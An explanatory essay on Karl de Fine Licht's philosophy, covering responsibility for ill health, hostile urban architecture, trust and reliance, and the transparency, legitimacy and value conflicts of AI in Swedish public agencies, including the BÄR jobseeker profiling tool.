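# Karl de Fine Licht on the legitimacy of AI in public decision-making

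## Who is Karl de Fine Licht, and what does he mean by legitimacy and trust?

Karl de Fine Licht is a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, who writes about when public bodies may use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions. Public decision-making here means making policy on behalf of a public body or deciding individual citizens' rights and burdens, such as who receives a benefit. He began publishing on AI in 2020. Before that he wrote about blame for illness, park benches and the vocabulary of town planning, and some of the concerns in his AI papers first appear in that earlier work.

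Chalmers lists Karl de Fine Licht as associate professor in Science, Technology and Society, within the Department of Technology Management and Economics. According to his Chalmers biography, he teaches ethics and technology at basic and advanced level, takes part in Tracks, a Chalmers programme of cross-disciplinary courses, and belongs to the management group of the Chalmers AI Research Centre (CHAIR). CHAIR's *AI Ethics and societal impact* lists him as co-director for the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. The co-director organises seminars and courses, supports researchers on ethical questions and helps to assess the centre's internal project proposals. His published articles on AI deal with public agencies, universities and workplaces rather than the risks of advanced systems.

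### Blame for illness

He defended his doctoral thesis in practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg on 12 February 2014, under the name Karl Persson de Fine Licht. The thesis, *Responsibility and health*, consists of four papers, two written with the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. It criticizes a proposal, made by both policymakers and researchers, that publicly funded health care should give lower priority to conditions caused by smoking, overweight or extreme sports because the patients are responsible for them.

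He doubted the premise. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for anything, since every act has causes outside the agent's control. Even a reader who rejects that argument has to allow for addiction and for ignorance that isn't the patient's fault. The core of the thesis is a psychological model of why people disagree about such cases. He and Björnsson proposed that people hold someone responsible for an outcome when they see that person's motives as a significant part of its explanation. The explanation they see depends on their perspective, so a nurse with one patient sees a man who chose to smoke, while an official who compares death rates between rich and poor districts sees income and housing rather than anyone's motives.

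In *The right perspective on responsibility for ill health*, the third of the four papers, Persson (2012) concluded that health-care staff should regard people as responsible for their ill health, but policymakers should not. He argued that blame in policymaking may weaken the will to help the sick and to remove the social causes of disease. For health-care staff, he appealed to autonomy and respect, and cited a study in which patients on long-term sick leave felt more able to return to work when staff treated them respectfully. He admitted that his conclusion about policymakers fails for anyone who ranks autonomy above the other values at stake.

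This argument concerns which way of seeing people does the most good in a given job. A critic could fairly reply that patients either are responsible or are not, regardless of which view is more useful. The fourth paper addresses that question for one group. It concludes that obese people are not responsible for being obese, which together with other arguments gives a reason to prioritise weight-loss surgery. This conclusion fits the role of the official who sets priorities better than that of the doctor, who should see the same patient as responsible according to the third paper.

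### Fair decisions about public space

Hostile architecture is design that keeps some people or activities out of a public place. Examples include benches too uneven to sleep on, spikes on window ledges, and metal studs that stop skateboarders. Most commentators had condemned it, but in *Hostile urban architecture*, de Fine Licht (2017) found their arguments hard to defend as objections to the practice in general.

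He noted that few empirical studies supported the claim that such designs do more harm than good, and that poor people can have interests on both sides. Bus passengers are among the worst off in many countries, and many of them feel unsafe at stops where others sleep or beg. He answered the objection that everyone has a right to public space by arguing that no plausible version of that right is absolute. It must sometimes give way, for instance to the claims of residents who want to feel safe where they live. He gave more weight to the objection from respect. On a Kantian view, a city that bolts studs to a kerb without first talking to the skateboarders treats them as objects whose opinion does not count. He therefore asked for a two-way conversation with the people affected before anything is installed. A majority that has considered the opponents' view may then go ahead.

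That is a demand on how a public body decides, and it is the closest the article comes to his later interest in procedure. It is a weak demand, because a council can meet it by hearing rough sleepers out, then outvote them and still take away their bench. De Fine Licht adds only that a restriction can be unfair if it is not reasonably sensitive to everyone's needs. He does not present any of this as a theory of legitimacy. In a note, he sets that subject aside as too complex, remarking that law as such gives nobody a moral reason to act and that only legitimate laws tend to.

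Three years later, de Fine Licht (2020) tried to clarify the vocabulary in *“Hostile architecture” and its confederates*. He calls a design hostile when it displays ill will towards a group or a behaviour and its makers either want to do harm or do not care whether they do. A design can display ill will through how it treats people as well as through what its makers intended. A defensive design is meant to prevent some outcome without ill will, and its makers try to reduce or compensate for the side effects. A disciplinary design, such as the standing benches at some railway stations, is meant to shape what people are motivated to do.

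So a bench that people can't sleep on may be hostile at a transport hub, while a similar one in a Swedish nature reserve is friendly because it was put there to give walkers a rest. De Fine Licht argues that planners need good reasons to create a hostile environment. They also need good reasons to create a disciplinary one if its goals differ from the public's and the public had no direct part in the decision. Applying these distinctions requires working out what the planners intended and how others interpret the result, which de Fine Licht concedes makes his definition somewhat less precise.

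Between these two articles, he and the philosopher Anna Folland wrote *Defining “Social Sustainability”* (De Fine Licht and Folland, 2019), about a phrase that developers and city governments use freely but define in incompatible ways. They set out nine conditions for a good definition but did not propose one. The conditions are agreement with ordinary language, coherence, precision, reliability (different people can apply it in the same way), measurability, simplicity, a link to what people value, usefulness for improving decisions, and "amorality", by which they mean that calling an outcome socially sustainable must not already settle that bringing it about is right.

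The conditions have a practical purpose. Some building firms, they report, had lost contracts because they misunderstood what the client meant by the term, and a vague term lets powerful actors use it to push their own agendas. They also remark that if planners use language laypeople cannot follow, citizens cannot participate properly, and the process risks being less democratic and to that extent less legitimate. This passing remark ties legitimacy to public understanding a year before de Fine Licht applied a similar idea to AI.

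De Fine Licht has since extended his interest in procedure to energy policy. In 2025 he published an article with Maria Håkansson on procedural justice in the development of large solar parks. Chalmers also lists him on a 2026–2029 project, funded by the Swedish Energy Agency, on legitimate decisions about where to put solar and wind power.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

"Legitimate" can mean two things. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a decision or decision-maker as rightful and worthy of acceptance. Normative legitimacy concerns whether the decision-maker actually has the right to decide, whatever people believe.

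Suppose a municipal board stops paying housing support to a family because the neighbours dislike them. The law entitles the family to the money, but nine in ten residents applaud the decision. It has a great deal of perceived legitimacy but no normative legitimacy. The reverse can also happen. A council can follow the law, hold open hearings, weigh the objections and approve a wind farm, and most of the village may still think it had no right to do so.

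Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments, but normative legitimacy requires an argument about law, fairness and authority, which a poll cannot replace. An agency could follow good advice on how to win acceptance and still have no right to do what it does. De Fine Licht's first paper on AI, written in 2020 with the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, is about perceived legitimacy.

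### Reliance and trust

In *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”* (2021), de Fine Licht and Bengt Brülde, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, first asked what a definition of trust is for. Social scientists want to explain why people cooperate, and policymakers want to know exactly what they should promote. De Fine Licht and Brülde then listed eight conditions for a good definition. Seven also appear in de Fine Licht's paper with Folland: ordinary language, precision, reliability, measurability, simplicity, value and usefulness for decisions. They dropped coherence and amorality from that paper's list and added explanatory power, which means that, other things equal, the better of two definitions is the one that helps a theory explain more.

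Their account starts from reliance. A relies on B for some result C when A judges that B makes C more probable. B can be a rope and C a safe climb. If B is a person or an organisation, A also believes that B is able to bring C about, is motivated to do so and has a reasonable opportunity. Trust is a special case of this. A trusts B to do C if and only if

- A relies on B to do C, and
- A does so because A judges that B feels morally obliged to do C, or responsible for caring about C.

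A taxi passenger may trust the driver to find the right address while believing that the driver dislikes her. This is a problem for Annette Baier's view, defended in 1986, that trust is reliance on another person's good will. De Fine Licht and Brülde can say that the passenger trusts the driver because she thinks he takes the job seriously and feels bound to do it. Suppose instead that she thinks the driver has a duty to take her there but doubts that he agrees. She would blame him if the trip went wrong, but she does not really trust him. This case counts against Philip Nickel's view that A trusts B when A ascribes an obligation to B and is open to blaming B for failing in it. De Fine Licht and Brülde's definition also explains why parents blame a negligent babysitter but people are merely disappointed when a rope snaps.

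*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a difficulty for any account that builds trust out of reliance: people can decide to rely on something for practical reasons, but they can't decide to trust for those reasons. A climber can decide to rely on a doubtful rope because there is no other way down, but it would be odd to decide to trust a stranger because trusting would be convenient. De Fine Licht and Brülde agree that people can choose to rely, and give the example of a prisoner who relies on a hostile camp guard to smuggle him out because there is nobody else. They leave open whether people can choose to trust. The second condition gives them a possible reply, since nobody can adopt a belief about another person's conscience merely because it would be useful. But they define reliance, too, as a set of beliefs about probability and motive. To keep those beliefs up, the prisoner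 has to concentrate on the ways the escape might succeed, which looks more like managing his own mind than making a choice.

The account covers institutions as well as individuals. People think that companies and governments have responsibilities, can recognise them, and are to blame for neglecting them. De Fine Licht and Brülde note that if collectives are not real agents, as some philosophers hold, then people can trust only their representatives. They are less consistent about distrust, writing first that one can distrust a government for its incompetence, and later that incompetence produces only an absence of trust, while distrust requires doubts about motive or character. The later position fits the definition better. The distinction matters in practice because a citizen who thinks the caseworkers mean well but are incompetent may change his mind if the agency hires better staff, while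 one who thinks they want to harm him probably will not. De Fine Licht and Brülde leave the question of when trust is justified for another paper.

Surveys seldom separate the two attitudes. The SOM Institute in Gothenburg, which regularly polls Swedes on society and politics, mostly asks how much confidence people have in the way institutions do their work, which on these definitions is a question about reliance. De Fine Licht returned to measurement in 2024 with Oscar Rydén, Björn Rönnerstrand and colleagues in *Exploring the measurement of political trust*, which covers six public agencies in Sweden. The study uses a multilevel statistical model, which analyzes individuals together with the groups they belong to. It is observational rather than experimental, so it can more easily show what trust is associated with than what causes it.

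### Machines that advise and machines that decide

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition of AI as the ability of a computer or robot to do tasks that people commonly associate with intelligent beings. The important kind for public agencies is machine learning. An employment office could write a rule that everyone who has been out of work for a year gets extra help. With machine learning, developers instead supply records of past jobseekers, including who found work and how soon, and the program adjusts a set of internal numbers until its predictions match the records as closely as it can. It then applies those numbers to new jobseekers. The Swedish Public Employment Service sorted jobseekers with a statistical profiling tool called BÄR, which de Fine Licht later studied with Alexander Berman and Vanja Carlsson.

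There can be millions of these numbers, and none of them need correspond to a reason that a caseworker could state. This is called the black box problem. An engineer may be able to print out every number and still be unable to tell a jobseeker why she fell below the line. Secrecy is a separate problem. A company that keeps a simple formula secret can fix that by publishing it, but publishing the code of a black box may explain nothing to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists opacity among the main ethical issues that AI raises, alongside privacy and bias.

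De Fine Licht and Brülde do not discuss AI, but their definitions apply to it easily enough. A caseworker can rely on a profiling tool as a climber relies on a rope. To trust it, she would have to think that the tool feels under an obligation, and few people think that of a statistical model. What a jobseeker can trust or distrust is the agency that uses the tool. (Someone who takes a fluent chatbot to have a conscience would count as trusting it, however mistaken, because the definition depends on what the trusting person believes.)

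An AI system can advise an official, who may depart from its recommendation, or it can decide a case itself, with the result sent out before any person has looked at the case. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an official with many cases to close by a deadline may accept whatever the system recommends, and its advice then works much like a decision.

De Fine Licht's account of blame in *AI Workslop* (2026) is about workplaces in general, but it also applies to such an office. Workslop is AI output that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. He argues that responsibility for it depends on control. Managers control workloads, deadlines and training, while workers control whether they use AI, how carefully they check the result and how much of the burden they pass on. Producing workslop is wrong when it puts substantial burdens on others that someone could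 reasonably have prevented, and permissible when the harm is minor or the structure of the work makes it unavoidable. As in the thesis, circumstances can excuse people. He would rather reform the structure than punish the worker, and he reserves sanctions for repeated, deliberate offloading and for high-stakes settings, which would presumably include an office that decides whether people receive their benefits.

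## How much should the public be shown of a decision made with AI?

In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argued that an agency that wants to be perceived as legitimate should give people the reasons for its decisions but generally keep the decision-making process out of public view. Many writers on AI in government have called on agencies to publish code and data so that the public can trust the results, but de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubted that trust would follow.

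Their definition of transparency is broad. An organisation becomes more transparent when it makes its workings or performance more available to somebody else, by whatever means. A government does this if it publishes the source code of a program that predicts reoffending for parole hearings, even if hardly anyone can read it. Drawing on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, they distinguish three degrees:

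- Transparency about the decision tells the public what the agency decided.
- Transparency in rationale also tells the public the reasons, and who is responsible.
- Transparency in process opens the making of the decision itself, including deliberations, data and source code.

These are degrees because each tends to include the one before it. For example, an agency can hardly explain a decision without revealing what it decided.

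De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht illustrate the choice with a sketch from the British television comedy *Little Britain*. A claimant waits while an official types in the details and then announces, "Computer says no." The claimant learns only the decision. If the official turned the screen round to show a decision forest, a model that combines many branching series of tests, she would disclose far more, but the claimant would be no better able to accept or dispute the refusal. They think this would only make the scene more absurd.

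They also divide the development and use of a public AI system into three phases. During goal-setting, decision-makers choose what the system is for, which data it may use and how to weigh conflicting goals. A city choosing which buildings to renovate might have the system consider the date of the last renovation and the cost of the work. If an old school is expensive to repair and a newer library is cheap, somebody has to decide how much each factor counts, which is a political choice. During coding, programmers select and clean the data and decide what error rates to tolerate and whether they may differ between groups. During implementation, officials use the results, or the system decides alone. If the system turns out to discriminate in use, it has to go back to an earlier phase.

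Full transparency would therefore cover the politicians' deliberations, the programmers' discussions, the training and test data, the source code and the records of how officials use the system.

### Four arguments for opening the process

One argument for full transparency is that decision-makers and programmers will work for the public good if they know the public is watching. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that code the public could understand would have to be much simpler than today's. Simple code is easier to game and gives companies less reason to innovate, so decisions would get worse. They see a different problem with open meetings, and quote the philosopher Sissela Bok, who held that every organisation needs some shelter in which to reason and plan. People in front of an audience find it hard to change their minds or ask questions that sound stupid, and an AI project requires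 many such questions. People being watched may also spend their time avoiding blame or signalling loyalty to their voters when a faulty system needs quick repair.

The point about meetings is stronger than the point about code, because an agency can publish complicated code unsimplified for the few people able to read it. The worry about gaming also applies to reasons, since an applicant who learns which facts count against her can try to change them.

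Defenders of full transparency also expect it to improve public understanding. The reply is that it overloads people with information. Someone who receives every document from all three phases has to search through them all to find the relevant page, and officials know that few people will try.

The argument from control comes from principal–agent theory, which studies how one party can supervise another that acts on its behalf and knows more than it does. If the public (the principal) can see what its representatives (the agents) are doing, it can give them new instructions or vote them out, and so delegate with more confidence. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht answer that disclosure can feed the suspicion that real politics happens elsewhere. People may suspect that the published code is not the code in use, or that it has a back door. They may also feel less in control after seeing how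 complicated the system is. In a note, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht compare these people to obese patients who try conventional treatment, fail to lose weight, and then feel less in control than when they thought they only had to apply themselves.

Finally, people may regard openness as fair in itself, whatever it reveals. A citizen who can't follow a neural network might still appreciate that the government has hidden nothing. The reply is that openness also reveals how decisions are made, which is often by muddling through, and people who expected a careful weighing of alternatives may be disappointed. This reply depends on evidence about how people react, and some of the evidence cited comes from Jenny de Fine Licht's own experiments.

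### What reasons can do

They argue that transparency in rationale brings most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. A short justification tells citizens what the agency decided, why, and whom to hold to account. Citizens can then respond when something looks wrong without monitoring everything, much as a town relies on fire alarms instead of patrols looking for smoke. Officials who know they will have to defend a decision have a motive to weigh it properly beforehand, and they can still deliberate in private. Giving reasons also shows respect, which may help those who lose to accept the result and move on.

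For the implementation phase, they give the example of a bank clerk whose AI assistant recommends refusing a loan. They use letters for the amounts, so the numbers here are invented. A customer with collateral of 49,900 kronor asks to borrow 200,000. The assistant explains that a loan of this size requires collateral of 50,000 kronor, because 12 per cent of past borrowers with less than that defaulted. If the customer thinks this is unfair, she can put her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal.

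The customer now knows that another 100 kronor would have changed the result, and she has somebody to argue with. But the explanation leaves out what share of borrowers above the line defaulted, which she would need to know to judge it. If it was 3 per cent, the bank has a reason for its rule, but if it was 11 per cent, the line barely predicts who will default, and the letter would be the same in either case. A justification can be clear, true and relevant and still be a poor reason, and she can find that out only by getting some of the data.

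De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht partly allow for this. They want auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms to have access to the workings, and they think decision-makers may need it too. The restriction to reasons applies only to the general public, and only as a default. They concede that their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". They leave open which reasons a democracy should accept as justifications, what makes a justification seem sincere, and whether people react differently when the reasons come from a machine. Even a good justification has to reach people, hold their attention, make sense to them and strike them as legitimate before it has any effect.

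### Reasons made up afterwards

Officials may decide for bad reasons and then come up with good ones to give the public. This is called window-dressing, and outsiders can detect it only by looking at the decision process, which the proposal keeps closed.

The reply relies on the political scientist Daniel Naurin's 2007 study of lobbyists in the European Union. Naurin found that lobbyists had to present serious, well-reasoned arguments even behind closed doors, where one would most expect them, of all people, to behave differently. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht infer that public and private conduct differ less than people suspect, and that a duty to justify decisions has a good chance of keeping officials aware that they serve the public.

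This is in slight tension with their case for shelter, which assumes that people are more willing to admit ignorance and change their minds in private. The two claims are compatible if privacy frees people to ask naive questions but not to argue openly for their own interests. Lobbyists who must persuade a sceptical official fit that description. But a committee whose members all want the same bad result has nobody to persuade, so Naurin's finding is less reassuring in that case.

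An explanation offers less assurance when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a lobbyist. Lobbyists give respectable arguments because they have listeners to win over and reputations to lose. A model that scores loan applications has neither. Its developers typically add the explanation with a second calculation that looks for a simple account of the output, and that account can be wrong even if nobody has lied. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's proposal makes this more likely. They say in a note that an AI system should give reasons for what it did, but need not describe how the decision came about unless that is part of the story it tells. Such an explanation could justify refusing a loan and still have little to do with what caused the refusal.

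Auditors can partly remedy this. If the bank's assistant claims that 50,000 kronor in collateral would have been enough, an auditor can enter that figure, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this over thousands of applications would show how often such explanations are accurate. The customer can't run the test herself, so de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's proposal needs the access for auditors that they mention as a concession.

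### The experiments behind the paper

The four arguments for full transparency closely match four mechanisms that Jenny de Fine Licht's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, identified as possible links between transparency and public acceptance: better policy, perceived fairness, understanding and a feeling of accountability. She reported five experiments in which participants read scenarios about policy decisions. The scenarios varied in how much they revealed about how the decision was made, and in what form. Transparency sometimes raised perceived legitimacy, but less consistently than politicians tend to assume. Justifications alone could raise it as much as fuller openness, or more.

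In one of the five, *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues used scenarios about representative decision-making in schools. They found that transparency can make people more willing to accept a procedure, but they called the idea of a straightforward positive link naive. In another, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argued that transparency works less well when a policy trades off human life or well-being. That experiment had over 1,000 participants, according to The Business of Government (2014). Across the thesis, decisions about life and death were the clearest cases in which openness lowered acceptance. A plausible explanation is that many people find it offensive to see anyone weigh a life against a budget, even when they know it is necessary.

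These results support the 2020 paper's doubts about openness in politics. They are weaker evidence about a jobseeker refused by an algorithm, because the scenarios concerned policies rather than decisions addressed to one person who must live with the result. The claim that publishing source code would damage acceptance was an extrapolation in 2020.

### Later tests with algorithms

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, came close to testing it. He separated access to an algorithm from explanation of its decision and measured how each affected trust in two scenarios: a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a good deal. Explanation had the larger effect, and some of it carried over to trust in the human official, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios.

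*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, but so did access to the algorithm, and transparency mattered more in the case with more discretion. These results are consistent with the advice to give reasons but not, at least in that setting, with the warning that opening the code will backfire.

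Naming who is accountable also seems to help, as the 2020 definition of transparency in rationale would suggest. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which accountability increased the perceived trustworthiness of both algorithms and bureaucrats more than access did.

The most detailed evidence on giving reasons comes from Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusals: an asylum seeker could not move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother got no place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate failed to get into a master's programme. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Participants rated fairness from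 1 to 7, and the table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule and why this applicant failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

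Participants rated the human decision as fairer on average in every condition, but reasons specific to the case shrank the gap. The gap was more than 0.47 points with no reason, an empty reason or a bare rule, and about 0.2 points with either kind of individual reason. This is good support for transparency in rationale if the goal is for the public to accept automated decisions. But Henning and Langenbach did not compare reasons with published code or open meetings, so they tested only half of the 2020 claim.

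The top row of the table fits poorly with that claim. A sentence about "applicable regulations" explains nothing, since every lawful decision follows them, yet it made both kinds of decision seem fairer. When a human signed the university's rejection, participants rated the empty sentence about as highly as a real explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a similar result. Its first experiment, with 717 participants, used a mock version of a system the Dutch police run and compared explanations of the procedure, the rationale and both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The paper suggests that citizens respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht also thought that reasons signal respect, but they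 expected reasons to work by informing people as well, which an empty sentence can't do.

Other recent experiments have tested the effects of transparency. In *Algorithmic governance* (2025), 842 senior administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland judged automated decisions in child protection. Transparency about the algorithm and leaving discretion to a human both raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among the administrators. In *Explaining Algorithms* (2026), Boulu-Reshef and Louafi asked national samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in fields from health to online commerce. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions, but worries about privacy remained.

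Surveys of the general public may also overstate how far the people affected by a decision trust AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them to guess realistically. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of the AI. In the bank example, the appeal to the clerk may therefore win over fewer refused applicants than a survey of the general public would suggest.

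### Acceptance and the right to decide

Even if all of this had supported the 2020 paper, it would concern perceived legitimacy and leave normative legitimacy open. Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise theorists who confuse the legitimacy of automated decision systems with public acceptance, or with values such as fairness and accuracy. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht mostly avoid this confusion, because they write "perceived legitimacy" throughout and often add that their advice holds if perceived legitimacy is the goal. But they sometimes omit that condition. At one point they say that decision-makers should "in general" choose the more limited form of transparency, and nothing they say about acceptance could establish that.

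Under a normative theory, the requirements would be partly the same. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a just society must treat people as equals and that they must be able to see that it does. He calls this second requirement publicity. It doesn't require every document to be open, and courts may keep a child's trial private. For an agency, it suggests that a decision should serve the aims of the democratic legislature, rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and come with those reasons in a form the person affected can understand. Swedish administrative law already has a similar rule, which applies whether or not an explanation makes anyone feel better. An authority must give a clarifying justification for a decision that can be expected to affect somebody more than marginally, unless this is obviously unnecessary.

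Publicity therefore favours reasons over source code, as de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht do, but it is harder to satisfy than their standard. The reasons given must be the ones on which the decision was actually based, which a machine's after-the-fact explanation does not guarantee. They must also be about the person affected, and the fact that 12 per cent of borrowers with too little collateral defaulted is about other people. A bank may use such figures to price its risks, but a public authority that withdraws a benefit because similar people have cheated has not shown that this claimant cheated. One possible answer is for the agency to justify its use of the tool publicly, rather than each decision, and to have humans hear the appeals. That protects citizens as a group better than it protects the claimant, who may never learn why the tool selected her.

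Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, would also widen the audience. He argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether power over them is legitimate, so those who hold it must be able to explain their decisions, and the computational tools behind them, to the community. Private letters to each applicant would not be enough, because each letter may look reasonable while the pattern across a thousand of them is discriminatory, and only someone who sees them together will notice.

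De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht can answer much of this by saying that they set out to explain how agencies gain acceptance, and that they leave the question of which reasons are normatively acceptable to future work. That answer is less convincing when an agency can gain acceptance without giving good reasons, as might be true of the university whose applicants were as content with "applicable regulations" as with a real explanation. If the university wants only acceptance, it has no reason to write the longer letter. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht could object that officials who never have to state real reasons will make worse decisions, and that the public will eventually notice. An experiment with a single letter can't test that prediction, because it concerns years of practice.

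## How should a public agency choose when the values it must respect conflict?

In 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service, Arbetsförmedlingen, launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers get training or guidance from a provider they choose. A profiling tool, BÄR, recommended who should have a place. The agency wanted accurate predictions, but it also had to justify its decisions, treat different groups fairly and stay within a budget. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) uses BÄR to show how an agency might choose when such demands conflict.

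### How BÄR sorted jobseekers

In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Alexander Berman (2024) uses agency reports and correspondence to describe the tool. The agency trained a neural network, a typical black box, on 1.1 million jobseeker profiles from a ten-year period. For each new jobseeker, the network used 26 kinds of personal information, such as age, gender and education, along with figures on income, unemployment and citizenship in her postal area. It then estimated the probability that she would have a job within six months.

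A second step combined this probability with how long she had already been unemployed to put her into one of three groups. The agency expected people "too near" the job market to manage with little help and thought those "too far away" needed something more intensive, so it gave places to the people in between. Because the agency occasionally moved the boundaries, partly to keep enrolment within its budget, two people in identical circumstances could get different answers at different times, which the letters to jobseekers did not mention.

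BÄR was formally an advisory system, but it came close to deciding cases. The caseworker who made the formal decision had instructions to follow its recommendation in most cases. To overrule a refusal, she had to contact a special working group that rarely allowed exceptions.

The letters also gave reasons, as de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht had recommended in 2020, but the reasons were unreliable. Time out of work always came first on the list of factors, whatever its role in the case. The agency ranked the rest with LIME, a method that builds a simple imitation of the network's behaviour around one case and identifies which factors matter in the imitation. LIME can produce different explanations of the same prediction. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finding work. BÄR places this person too near the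 job market, and the letter cites age as a reason, even though age lowered the estimate and so counted against that result.

Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined BÄR as a test of trustworthy AI. AI is trustworthy in this sense if it and the institution around it meet conditions such as accuracy, explainability, fairness, legality and accountability. They found that the network was opaque and that the agency's managers did not fully understand it technically. Saving money often took priority over ethical questions and over involving the people affected. They recommended that the agency include jobseekers in the process, teach managers and staff more about AI, and make better use of its skilled employees.

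In April 2023, the agency replaced the model they studied, after several reviews had found room for improvement, according to its report to the government (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023). The new model is a survival model, which estimates how long something takes to happen, and it includes the time a person has been registered as a jobseeker. The caseworker's overall assessment now decides the outcome, whatever the tool's result. The agency's undated web page, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, still describes a statistical tool for Prepare and Match, and another agency document, *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna*, describes further changes to the programme planned for 2026. So a successor to BÄR's first version appears to be in use. De Fine Licht's 2025 article analyses the first version and does not mention the replacement.

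### Three ways to rule out an option

De Fine Licht says an agency should first define its values precisely and ask what each is for. Some values are derivative, meaning they matter because they serve a more basic value. If explainability matters only because it lets people contest a refusal, and a good appeals office would let them do so equally well, then using a less explainable model may sacrifice nothing important. Other values are fundamental, meaning a public body must uphold them and they do not reduce to anything else. For Sweden, he takes these from an official list of six principles of good administration: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service. He adds a government instruction to prioritise people furthest from the labour market.

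De Fine Licht borrows three principles from decision theory and the philosophy of value for conflicts between derivative values. In these principles, x and y stand for two AI systems the agency could adopt.

- Dominance: x dominates y if x is at least as good as y on every criterion and better on at least one. The agency should drop y.
- Supervaluationism: a vague word such as "transparent" has several reasonable precise readings. If x is better than y on every one of them, x is determinately better, and the agency can drop y without choosing a reading.
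- Maximality, from the economist Amartya Sen: x is maximal if no available y is better than x. The agency may choose any maximal option.

Maximality is a weaker requirement than the usual one of choosing the best option, which must be at least as good as every other. Suppose C is worse than B, and nobody can rank A against either of them. Then A and B are both maximal, though neither is best. The agency can still rule out C.

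The third principle, maximality, adds less than its place in the list suggests. Dominance and supervaluationism give conditions under which one system is better than another. Maximality adds the rule that an agency should not choose a system when another is better, which anyone applying the first two principles already accepts. Its main contribution is to let the agency stop once it has ruled out those systems, without producing a complete ranking.

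### Running the test on BÄR

De Fine Licht reports these accuracy figures for the agency's models:

| Model | Accuracy | Can people follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 57% | – |
| Linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each factor | 66% | Yes |
| Neural network (the one in use) | 68% | No |
| Small decision tree combined with six linear models | 74% | Largely |

He also gives a figure of 10 per cent for caseworkers' predictions of long-term unemployment. Experienced officials are unlikely to do so much worse than chance, so this figure probably measures something else and does not belong in the comparison.

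De Fine Licht first compares the network with the linear model. Neither dominates, because the network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. Supervaluationism doesn't separate them either, because the network does better on every reading of accuracy and the linear model on every reading of legal justification. He then suggests that maximality may favour the linear model, because the network does worse on legality and democracy without a sufficient advantage in accuracy. But maximality provides no way to judge whether an advantage is sufficient. Deciding that two percentage points are too few to make up for a loss of legality requires weighing the two values against each other, and he turned to these principles because there was no agreed way to do that. He does concede that the result is not clear-cut.

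The 74 per cent model is a much better candidate for dominance because it is six percentage points more accurate than the network and easier to interpret. Yet de Fine Licht leaves it out of the elimination step and introduces it only later, when he discusses technical improvements. He argues that even a small gain matters when the agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. That argument applies to the 74 per cent model, which would get about 6,000 more decisions right in every 100,000 than the network did.

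The figures seem comparable if treated with some caution. According to Berman, the comparison uses the same data and the same limit on the number of places. Without that limit, a rule that gave everyone a place would score higher than any of the models, so "accuracy" here means accuracy at filling a restricted number of places. Berman takes the 66 and 68 per cent from one agency report and the 74 per cent from another, whose title indicates a focus on how long people have been registered. If the better model made fuller use of that information, some of its lead may come from the data it used, and a neural network with the same data might catch up. That would be a reason not to conclude that simple models generally beat networks, but it wouldn't justify keeping a network that did worse.

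De Fine Licht offers two reasons why the agency might still prefer the network. The first is that neural networks have outperformed linear models elsewhere and may do so here in future. The second is that the Swedish government directed agencies in 2021 to adopt AI, and it is doubtful whether linear models and simple decision trees strictly count as AI.

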